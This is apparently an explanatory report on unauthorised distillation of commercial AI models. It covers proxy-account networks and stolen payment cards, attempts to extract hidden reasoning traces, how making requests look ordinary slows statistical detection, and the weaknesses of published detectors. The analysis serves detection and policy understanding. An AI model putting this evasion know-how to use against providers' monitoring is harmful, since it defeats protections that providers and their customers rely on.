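# Why large distillation campaigns are detected late, and how they are attributed

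## Distillation campaigns and the delays in catching them

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Since early 2025, however, US developers have complained that competitors distil models without the owner's permission, sending them very large numbers of requests and training competing products on the responses. A coordinated effort to collect responses in this way is a distillation campaign. Providers (the companies that run the teacher models and sell access to them) measure campaigns in exchanges, each made up of one request and its response. A provider needs time to notice a campaign, stop it, and work out which organisation was behind it, and it cannot take back the responses it sends in the meantime.

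### From compression to sampled text

Distillation began as a way to compress models. Averaging the predictions of many neural networks usually works better than using any one of them, but running them all for every user is slow and expensive. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that a single small model could learn what a large collection had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, credited that work, generalised the method and called it distillation.

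They started from the fact that a trained classifier produces more than its best guess. Given a picture of a BMW, it assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects how the model generalises. Such ratios are useful training material, but the probabilities are so close to zero that they barely influence training. The remedy was to divide the network's raw scores z by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities q:

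q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two classes score 5 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%. A temperature of 4 gives 73% and 27%, so the less likely class has more influence on the student's training. The student trains on these "soft targets" at the same high temperature, then uses a temperature of 1 after training.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit (its "soft targets"), it made 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they adjusted a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about what a 3 looks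 like.

Customers of a commercial language model mostly receive text rather than a table of probabilities. The meaning of "distillation" has loosened accordingly, and the AI newsletter Interconnects notes in *The distillation panic* that people now use the word for almost any training of a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. In the simplest version, a lab sends prompts, saves the replies and trains its own model to reproduce them, one fragment of text at a time. Each fragment is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it carries less information than a soft target would, which is probably one reason campaigns collect so many replies. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, says in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student's eventual capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the lab can obtain and partly on its computing power.

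### Where permission ends

The training step is the same whether or not the teacher's developer has agreed to it. OpenAI offers distillation to its customers as a service, but its Services Agreement forbids them, with some exceptions, to use outputs to develop competing models (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its Claude models in China, so a Chinese lab that uses Claude also breaches a regional restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for secret, large-scale efforts to copy a model's abilities into another model without the developer's consent. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum prefer "adversarial distillation".

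Nearly all the published accusations are by US companies against Chinese ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a motive in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026): export controls on chips have left Chinese developers with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which they try to make up by other means. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in China, argues that US labs have recast a "widely accepted industry technique" as theft and a security threat.

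Anthropic and the US agencies both call distillation a legitimate technique. The dispute is over whether particular companies broke the provider's terms by collecting particular outputs, and whether they used fraud to do it. No court has ruled on the allegations, which IBTimes UK describes as mainly a matter of breached service agreements.

### What a campaign collects

A student model can learn from the teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments about which answers are better, as OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Answers are the simplest to use because a coding request and the working code returned for it can become a training example with almost no changes.

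Reasoning traces are the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers. They can contain steps that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable for training a student model. Providers therefore hide, summarise or encrypt them, and much of the recent contest between providers and distillers has been over attempts to extract them.

A teacher's grades can be used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. A good scorer is hard to build, but a strong teacher can serve as one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade work against rubrics, so that Claude in effect supplied the reward for another model's training. Campaigns may also ask the teacher to write tens of thousands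 of tasks.

This mixture makes the number of exchanges a rough measure of a campaign. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June 2026 to Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai. Most of them served to clean up outputs that Zhipu had already harvested. A million such exchanges add as much to the total as a million fresh reasoning traces, but the two differ considerably in how useful they are to a student model.

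### Routes of access

A lab's most direct route to a model is an ordinary account with the provider, for either the API (the interface through which programs send requests) or a consumer subscription. The NSA, CISA and FBI report in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. Labs can also reach the models through cloud platforms, which host them for their own customers, and through aggregators, which offer models from many companies through one interface. According to the three agencies, aggregators automatically obscure the data that would identify the user.

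A proxy network is a reseller's pool of accounts that passes customers' requests to a model and hides who sent them. The US agencies and Anthropic call these services "transfer stations", and Anthropic calls the sprawling account structure behind them a "hydra cluster". When the provider bans one account, the reseller replaces it with another. Anthropic says the resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

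When a campaign runs through a proxy network, linking its accounts is a separate task from attributing it. Linking means establishing that separate accounts belong to a single operation, and attribution means naming the organisation behind a campaign with a stated degree of confidence. A provider that links a thousand accounts may have found only the reseller. Anthropic found requests from three different labs passing through the same pools.

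Some labs obtain outputs without running a conventional campaign. Proxy operators often save their customers' conversations, and Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such transcripts from data vendors. In that case, the provider's logs contain only the requests of the original users, who may not have known that anyone was saving their conversations. Anthropic also accuses some labs of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and storing the responses.

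### The order of events

An invented campaign makes the delays easier to define. Suppose that a lab collects 20,000 exchanges a day and that its student needs 560,000.

| Date | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | First extraction | |
| 30 March | The lab has enough data | 560,000 exchanges |
| 20 April | Detection: the provider recognises that a campaign exists | Detection lag: 49 days |
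| 24 April | Disruption: the provider cuts off access | Volume before disruption: 1,060,000 exchanges |
| 15 June | Attribution: the provider names the lab internally | Attribution lag: 56 days |
| 31 August | Publication | Disclosure lag: 77 days |
| 21 September | The lab releases the student | |

The detection lag is the time from a campaign's first extraction to its detection. The attribution lag is the time from detection to attribution, and the disclosure lag is the time from attribution to publication. The volume before disruption is the number of exchanges the campaign completed before the provider stopped it.

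The provider cannot see the event of 30 March, but that event determines how much the rest matters. If the provider had cut off access three weeks sooner, the lab would still have collected 640,000 exchanges, enough to train the student fully. A cutoff four weeks sooner would have left it with 500,000, which is too few. Real training has no such sharp threshold, but the example shows how a faster response can cut the volume by about 40% and still come too late.

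The attribution and disclosure lags add nothing to the volume once access has ended, but they matter because disruption may not last. In May 2026, in a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic banned the accounts of a relay platform that served life-science researchers, and the operator was back within days. Anthropic says that, partly for this reason, it tries to attribute the activity to an organisation and then act against all of it, instead of banning proxy accounts one by one. This approach presumably has a drawback, since a provider that waits for attribution before acting leaves the campaign running. A long disclosure lag can also leave other providers without a warning, unless the first provider has privately shared what it knows.

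The steps in the table can happen in a different order. Attribution can come before disruption, and a lab can release its student model long before anyone publishes an accusation, or even before the provider has noticed anything. Anthropic says it detected the campaign it attributes to MiniMax while collection was still under way and before the student was released, and it presented this as unusually good visibility.

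### Reading the published dates and counts

Almost all the figures come from the companies whose models were targeted, and those companies have interests in the matter. Anthropic, for instance, used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders have had little to check. Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it tied part of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models.

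The date of a provider's announcement is only the latest date by which it had detected the campaign. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, places the earliest observed activity in the first week of July, about three months before the announcement. But OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July, 27 days after it began, according to Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Detection therefore took at most 27 days, unless routine abuse controls cut the campaign off and OpenAI recognised it only afterwards.

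Uncertainty about the start date has the opposite effect. A provider may have missed a campaign's earliest activity, in which case the true detection lag is longer than the published dates suggest. Often providers publish no start date. Anthropic's February disclosure gives total exchanges for three campaigns but not when any of them began, and its September figures cover periods such as 14 days in July, which may not span the whole campaign. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has also said that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. That figure, if correct, can only describe the campaigns Anthropic recognised.

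The other caution is that proof that a lab collected outputs is not proof that it trained on them, or that the training improved the student model. A request has to succeed, the lab has to keep the response and use it in a training run, and the run has to produce a better model than the lab would otherwise have had. The provider's logs cover the request and the response, but the remaining steps normally take place on the lab's own machines. Tom's Hardware noted that the roughly 16,000 requests OpenAI counted in July were attempts at extraction and "not necessarily successful".

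Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If that description is accurate, Anthropic's records are evidence that SenseTime used the outputs as well as collected them, which a provider can only occasionally show. The records still do not show how much the outputs improved SenseTime's model. Measuring that would require training the same student model with and without the teacher's outputs, as Hinton and colleagues did when they got 74 errors with them and 146 without. Only the accused lab could run that comparison on its own commercial model, and it has little reason to publish the result.

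Official accounts can blur the distinction too. The NSA, CISA and FBI include GPT-5 in their list of US models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so DeepSeek cannot have trained the original R1 on GPT-5's outputs. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, or they may have failed to separate what DeepSeek collected from what it used. Moonshot denied in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 model was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

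## How much output is enough to transfer a capability

The lab in the invented campaign needed exactly 560,000 exchanges. Nobody outside the accused labs knows the equivalent figure for a real commercial model, but researchers have trained many smaller student models on datasets of known size and published the scores. In one experiment, 1,000 well-chosen examples markedly improved a model at competition mathematics. In another, a smaller model was still getting better at programming well past 100,000 examples.

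### Style before ability

Early tests suggested that copying a commercial model achieved little. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, examined open models fine-tuned on the replies of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The open models took on the proprietary models' style and persona and became better at following instructions. They gained much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, though crowd workers who rated the replies had trouble seeing how far they still fell short. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model (the general-purpose model before fine-tuning), but that if two groups have equally competent base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's model.

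Base models have improved since then, and training examples have become much longer. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset held 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. The 2025 OpenThoughts 3 dataset holds 1.2 million examples and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 tokens per example. Much of the extra length is reasoning. Student models in 2023 were typically trained on problems with short answers, without the steps, wrong turns and checks included in 2025 training examples.

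### Experiments with reasoning traces

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest dataset that would produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini. They then picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

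DeepSeek worked on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 804,745 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning examples, and the company trained smaller open models on roughly that much data. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose such data, then built a set of 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, as the teacher.

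The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. All the student models are versions of Qwen2.5.

| Student size | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | None | 0 | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| 32 billion | Gemini | 1,000, random | 36.7 | 52.0 |
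| 32 billion | Gemini | 1,000, selected | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| 32 billion | Gemini | 59,000 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| 7 billion | None | 0 | 15.0 | 24.6 |
| 7 billion | QwQ-32B | 12,000 | 34.0 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | QwQ-32B | 100,000 | 54.3 | 51.0 |
| 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 51.3 | 33.2 |
| 7 billion | QwQ-32B | 1,200,000 | 69.0 | 53.7 |

The larger student solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems after training on the selected 1,000 examples, up from 8, and 16 after training on all 59,000. The one-problem difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment cannot show whether the other 58,000 examples helped. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples produced a much better student, but DeepSeek also used a different teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could match that result.

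The smaller student's AIME score rose by 19 points with the first 12,000 examples, by 20 with the next 88,000 and by 15 with the last 1.1 million. On average, each example in the first group added over 100 times as much to the score as each one in the last. Guha and colleagues changed some training settings with the size of the dataset, so these figures show only roughly how the score depends on the number of examples.

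Scores on other tests followed different curves. On MATH500, an easier mathematics test, the same student went from 70.8% to 84.0% with 12,000 examples, but only to 90.0% with 1.2 million. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it went from 36.2% to 43.7% with 100,000 examples and to 64.5% with 1.2 million. A campaign that had collected 100,000 exchanges could therefore have most of the gain from 1.2 million on MATH500, but only about a quarter of it on LiveCodeBench.

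Careful selection of examples can also make up for having fewer of them. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on 100,000 QwQ examples beat DeepSeek's student, trained on 800,000, on both tests in the table. The comparison is slightly unfair to DeepSeek's student, which started from a different variant of Qwen2.5 and had about 200,000 samples devoted to tasks such as writing and translation.

### What the student must already have

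Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that 1,000 examples were enough because Qwen had already absorbed a great deal of reasoning from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining, and the examples merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states more firmly that the result reveals an ability "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment fits that explanation but does not test it directly.

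Guha and colleagues found that the starting model matters. They trained Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size that had been much weaker at mathematics, on the same 100,000 examples. Qwen reached 54.3% on AIME 2024. Llama rose from under 5% to 37.0%, a large gain that still left it behind Qwen. Gudibande and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about base models two years earlier.

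The reasoning traces matter just as much. In a separate test, Guha and colleagues removed the self-reflection from 12,000 examples, which cut their average length from about 11,600 tokens to 328. The student scored 34.0% on AIME after training on the full examples but only 5.0% after training on the shortened ones, below the 15.0% it scored before either. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a model trained to operate websites. The model completed 41.5% of its tasks when the training examples included full reasoning and 33.6% when they included none. It completed 26.8% when each block of reasoning was cut off after 250 characters, presumably because it learned to stop reasoning partway through.

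Every figure in the table therefore assumes that the lab can obtain usable reasoning along with the answer.

### Why returns diminish

Adding more examples yields smaller and smaller gains, partly because a student makes some kinds of mistake much more often than others, and training removes the common ones first. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), Llama 3.1's average over five benchmarks rose from 71.8% with 16,500 examples to 79.7% with 88,900, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. A student that starts with fewer mistakes also has less to gain. DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 77.9% to 80.6%. These were single training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little by themselves.

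A small student may also run out of capacity. *AgentArk* (2026) used a teacher with 32 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion. A moderate amount of data could help the student, but further data often made it no better or even worse. The form of the examples matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), adding reasoning examples first improved a student's estimates of how likely each answer was, then worsened them.

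A stronger teacher doesn't reliably help either. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was often a worse teacher than QwQ-32B, and that students had more trouble learning from models whose reasoning was unlike their own. Guha and colleagues also preferred QwQ-32B, even though R1 beat it by 23 points on one of their science tests. They also took the 1,000 questions from *s1* and replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of other models. The student's AIME score fell from 56.7% to 40.0% with Claude 3.7's reasoning but stayed at 56.7% with R1's.

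Most of this evidence comes from small students and from questions with short, checkable answers, but the campaigns of 2026 have often targeted the ability to work through long tasks with software tools. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) extends the OpenThoughts project to models with that ability. The curves for long tasks could well look more like the one for programming, where the student needed far more data, than the one for easy mathematics.

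### From exchanges to examples

A lab usually needs several exchanges for each training example it keeps, so the number of exchanges a provider counts is usually larger than the number of examples the student trains on. The *s1* project started with 59,029 questions. It lost about 5,000 to technical errors and another 2,500 to formatting problems, then dropped every question that either of two existing models could already solve, which left 24,496. It selected 1,000 of these for training, or about one for every 59 exchanges.

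Discarding wrong answers further raises the number of exchanges a lab needs. DeepSeek asked for several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. When Muennighoff and colleagues collected new responses from DeepSeek-R1 to their 1,000 questions, an automatic grader judged 63.0% of them correct. At that rate, a lab would need about 1.27 million exchanges to gather 800,000 correct examples. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning may fail more often. A model that takes 30 steps to repair a program may use 30 exchanges to produce one complete example.

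A careful lab can avoid much of this waste by choosing its questions before it contacts the teacher. Guha and colleagues started with 3 million mathematics questions and used cheap models to decide which were worth asking. They put each chosen question to the teacher 16 times, so about 53,000 questions yielded 850,000 examples. Discarding doubtful answers did not significantly improve results, so they kept every answer. They presumably used about one exchange per example, compared with 59 in the *s1* project.

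### Collection time

The published accusations against Alibaba give two rates, 640,000 and 3 million exchanges a day. If every exchange yielded one usable example, a campaign at those rates would collect the datasets described above in the following times.

| Examples | At 640,000 a day | At 3 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 59,000 | 2.2 hours | 28 minutes |
| 100,000 | 3.8 hours | 48 minutes |
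| 800,000 | 30 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 1,200,000 | 45 hours | 9.6 hours |

If only one exchange in ten were usable, collecting 800,000 examples would take 12.5 days at the lower rate and under three days at the higher one. Even then, if detection took a few weeks, a lab could finish before the provider noticed.

Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. In that time, a campaign would complete about 53,000 exchanges at the lower rate and 250,000 at the higher one. The first figure is nearly as large as the whole *s1* collection. However, a new campaign is unlikely to start at full speed, and a lab that spreads its requests over many weeks to avoid notice gives up some of that speed.

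Sending the requests is also only part of the work. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset, especially when each prompt needs a software environment for the model to act in. A lab can do that work before it sends any requests, when the provider has nothing to detect. After collecting the outputs, the lab still has to train the student, which Lambert expects to take most of the effort.

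### The dispute over rival models

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made "meaningful" and "substantial" gains by distilling Claude. He acknowledged that Anthropic could not say precisely how large the gains were. Klein argued that developers increasingly stay ahead through reinforcement learning, and that distillation lets a rival extract the capabilities it produces. The three companies had not replied to Fox News's requests for comment by publication.

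DeepSeek's R1 learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning and scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek trained a student model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The student scored 72.6%, so most of R1's ability on this test passed to it through text.

But *DeepSeek-R1* also shows that a lab can develop this capability without a teacher. An earlier version of the model, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone and went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same test. That took 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than 5 million attempts by a very large model. The contrast with a few hours of fine-tuning helps explain Anthropic's claim that distillation delivers capabilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost. However, R1-Zero was much larger than the students, so the comparison doesn't measure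 the saving exactly.

Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and worked on the open model Olmo 3, makes the most detailed sceptical case. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, his response to Anthropic's February disclosure, he argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. This seems right for the model as a whole, although a gain in one narrow area remains possible. In the experiments above, 100,000 examples did transform a student with 7 billion parameters, but that student started with little reasoning ability, whereas DeepSeek had been training reasoning models for over a year. DeepSeek also spread its exchanges over several purposes, including grading and rewriting politically sensitive answers.

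Lambert's view of the other two companies is much closer to Klein's. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion, enough to "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held 20 billion tokens. His assumption may be too high, because DeepSeek's samples averaged about 5,400 tokens. At that length the total would be 88 billion, still more than four times the Olmo 3 set. Lambert nonetheless doubted that distillation was crucial to what these labs could do.

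His main reason concerns reinforcement learning, which Klein also raised. Most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, and another model's outputs cannot replace them. Distillation can therefore give a student a good starting point, but the lab still has to do the rest of the training itself. Lambert added later in 2026 that reinforcement learning's share of the work was growing, so distillation mattered less than it once had. He also thought that Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably come out too late to influence Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

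This is a good argument against the idea that a lab can copy a leading model just by collecting its outputs. It is weaker against Klein's claim, because a better starting point can itself be a substantial gain. OpenThoughts offers some evidence of this, since its student, trained only on a teacher's examples, averaged higher on 12 tests than comparable open models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Those models were all small, and Lambert may well be right that the balance is different for the largest ones.

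Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April 2026 that the volume of high-quality training data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes, and that developers therefore look for ways to generate it automatically, including distillation. Lambert agrees that such data is important. But the teacher does not always have to be an American model. Open models can produce the data too, and in the experiments with mathematics they were often the better teachers. Claude was harder to replace in early 2026 for long tasks with software tools, where Lambert thought no other model quite matched it. He expected that advantage to fade within months.

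Others have gone further than Lambert. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect of distilling leading models "oversold" and argues that the Chinese labs would not slow down much without it, although it grants that the outputs are an excellent starting point for reasoning. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent labs and milder for large technology companies, which have their own data. Neither prediction is based on a measurement, and neither is Klein's "substantial". The three claims are partly compatible, because a lab could gain several months in one area from Claude's outputs and still recover fairly quickly if it lost access to them.

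## Why a campaign is hard to see in ordinary traffic

A provider has to examine many requests together to detect a distillation campaign, because a single request can look ordinary. A lab that asks Claude to repair a program so that it can train its own model on the result sends much the same request as a software company with a broken program. In February 2026, Anthropic described a typical distillation prompt, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and set out its reasoning in full, as many ordinary customers also ask it to do. According to Anthropic, the pattern becomes clear only when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

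### How evidence accumulates

Statisticians measure the evidence in a request by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a campaign account would send it divided by the probability that an ordinary account would. Before looking at any requests, the provider sets prior odds based on how common campaign accounts are. It then multiplies those odds by each request's likelihood ratio to get the current odds that the account belongs to a campaign.

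Adding is easier than multiplying, so statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of each ratio and express the evidence in units called nats. If a campaign account's requests contribute D nats each on average, the provider needs about n of them:

n ≈ ln(target odds / prior odds) / D

In a sequential test, the provider recalculates the odds after every request and stops as soon as they reach the target. Abraham Wald worked out the theory in the 1940s, and he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies Wald's formula to distillation campaigns.

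Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign and that the provider wants odds of 99 to 1 before it bans an account. Suppose also that each campaign request adds 0.02 nats of evidence, which means that a campaign account is about 2% more likely than an ordinary one to send such a request.

n ≈ ln(99 × 999) / 0.02 ≈ 11.5 / 0.02 ≈ 575

| Requests seen | Odds that the account belongs to a campaign |
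|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 |
| 1 | 1 to 979 |
| 100 | 1 to 135 |
| 345 | About even |
| 575 | 99 to 1 |

The number of requests needed depends much more on the evidence in each request than on how rare campaign accounts are or what odds the provider requires. If campaign accounts were ten times rarer, the provider would need about 690 requests. If it instead required odds of 9,999 to 1, it would need about 806. But if the lab made its requests look a little more ordinary, so that each added only 0.005 nats of evidence, the provider would need 2,300.

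Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours. An account would have to send nearly five requests a minute to reach 575 in that time. Some accounts may well be that busy, but a typical request in the campaigns Anthropic catches quickly probably also gives its classifiers more than 0.02 nats of evidence.

Suppose the campaign has 25,000 accounts. If the provider judges each one separately, about 14.4 million exchanges pass before it has enough evidence against all of them. If it can link the accounts in groups of 100, it needs 575 requests from each of 250 groups, or about 144,000 exchanges. (This assumes that the prior odds for a group are the same as for a single account.) The 14.4 million exchanges exceed every training set described in the previous section. Even 144,000 would be enough to supply the 100,000 examples that transformed a student with 7 billion parameters, if most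 of them were usable.

Both totals assume that requests are independent, so that each one adds 0.02 nats regardless of what the account sent before. But real requests come in runs, and a customer who uses a slightly suspicious template once will probably use it a thousand times. A provider that treats every repetition as new evidence will become almost certain of something false. If ten requests in a row carry only as much information as one, the provider needs 5,750 requests per account or group.

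Linking the wrong accounts makes a campaign harder to detect and puts ordinary customers at risk of a ban. With differences this small, an ordinary customer's requests lower the odds that a group is a campaign about as fast as a campaign's requests raise them. If a group contains 80 campaign accounts and 20 ordinary ones, all equally busy, the average evidence per request falls from 0.02 to 0.012 nats. The provider then needs about 960 requests, and if it bans the whole group it cuts off 20 innocent customers. If fewer than half the accounts belong to the campaign, the evidence on average counts against a campaign, so the group looks safer as the provider collects more requests. Proxy networks that mix distillation with unrelated traffic can produce such groups.

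### Traffic signals and their innocent explanations

According to Anthropic, the hallmarks of a distillation campaign include highly repetitive prompts and a very large volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, especially those valuable for training. Traffic from business software often has both features. A company that sells a coding assistant may put the same instructions in front of every customer's request, and all the requests will concern code. Bulk data processing is also repetitive, although sorting a million product reviews into categories produces short answers that would teach a competitor little.

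Evaluations are harder to tell apart from distillation. A customer deciding which model to buy may send thousands of test questions in one format and on one subject. A distiller may choose the same questions, since public sets of difficult problems with known answers are useful for both purposes.

Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, and interpreted them as an attempt to spread the work across accounts. Legitimate companies also pay for many employees' accounts with one card, and their scheduled jobs may all start on the hour. Shared payments are therefore better evidence that accounts are connected than that they are part of a campaign. Accounts that don't share a payment method may still be part of one campaign, because a proxy network can pay for them with different stolen cards.

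The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription. A team of developers sharing a subscription can keep it close to its limit day and night. One person typing questions could not do this, but a programmer who leaves several coding agents running overnight might. The agencies also advise providers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for throughput on the scale of a large business. A company that has just moved an existing product from another provider would show both signs on its first day.

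These signals often have a common cause, so a provider cannot multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent. For example, a company that runs a benchmark from ten accounts on a single bill produces repetitive prompts, narrow focus, shared payments and synchronised timing, all for one innocent reason. If each signal had a likelihood ratio of 10 and the provider treated the four as independent, initial odds of a campaign of 1 to 999 would become about 10 to 1. If the last three signals added no evidence beyond the first, the correct odds would be about 1 to 100.

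Even a very accurate classifier flags many innocent customers when campaigns are rare. In *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Anthropic claimed a false positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of them belong to campaigns, and its classifier finds all 1,000. If it also flagged 0.1% of the others, that would add 999 innocent customers, about half of all the accounts flagged. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, and the calculation would change if the rate applied to requests instead of accounts.

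### Detectors that look at the requests

Researchers were looking for extraction attacks in streams of requests before ChatGPT existed. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and Marchal (2018) proposed a detector that measures the distances between an account's successive queries and checks how closely those distances follow a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution (*D-ADD*, 2025). Some attacks of the time combined genuine images with artificial ones, which disturbed this distribution. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected all earlier extraction attacks with no false positives.

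PRADA's success depended on how those attacks generated their queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tried PRADA's original procedure on text. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues' detector analyzes a window of traffic instead of a single query or account. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the requests in the window differ, as a group, from past ordinary traffic. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

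In tests on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, with 1,500 requests per window, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary windows. It caught every window in which the attacker sent at least a quarter of the requests, 93.7% of those in which the attacker sent a tenth, and 59.0% of those in which the attacker sent a twentieth. In a separate test on five of the combinations, where the attacker sent a twentieth of the requests, the detector caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100.

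If attack queries make up a twentieth of a 1,500-request window, the window contains 75 of them. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign and all accounts were equally busy, it would contain one or two. The detector also needs a clean record of past traffic, which a provider that has missed a long campaign doesn't have. When Liu and colleagues let attack queries make up 1% of that record, detection at the one-twentieth share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When attack queries made up 5% of the record, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of ordinary windows.

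Khilar, an independent researcher, tested similar methods on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. He added 50 campaign accounts to each week's traffic, each about as active as an ordinary account. In the weeks he used for development, monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. Liu and colleagues' method caught a campaign based on a mathematics dataset in 60% of weeks, but raised false alarms in 11.6%, against a target of 1%. Real traffic changes from week to week, and Khilar found that thresholds set on early weeks soon stopped working.

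Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. The "two-scale test" picks the accounts that contribute most to the unusual traffic and scores how concentrated their topics are. "Hollowed selection" first discounts how unusual each account is on its own, so a group can stand out because its members all differ from normal in the same direction, even if only slightly. Khilar finalized both methods, then ran them once on 17 later weeks he had not used before. The table gives the share of weeks in which they raised an alarm.

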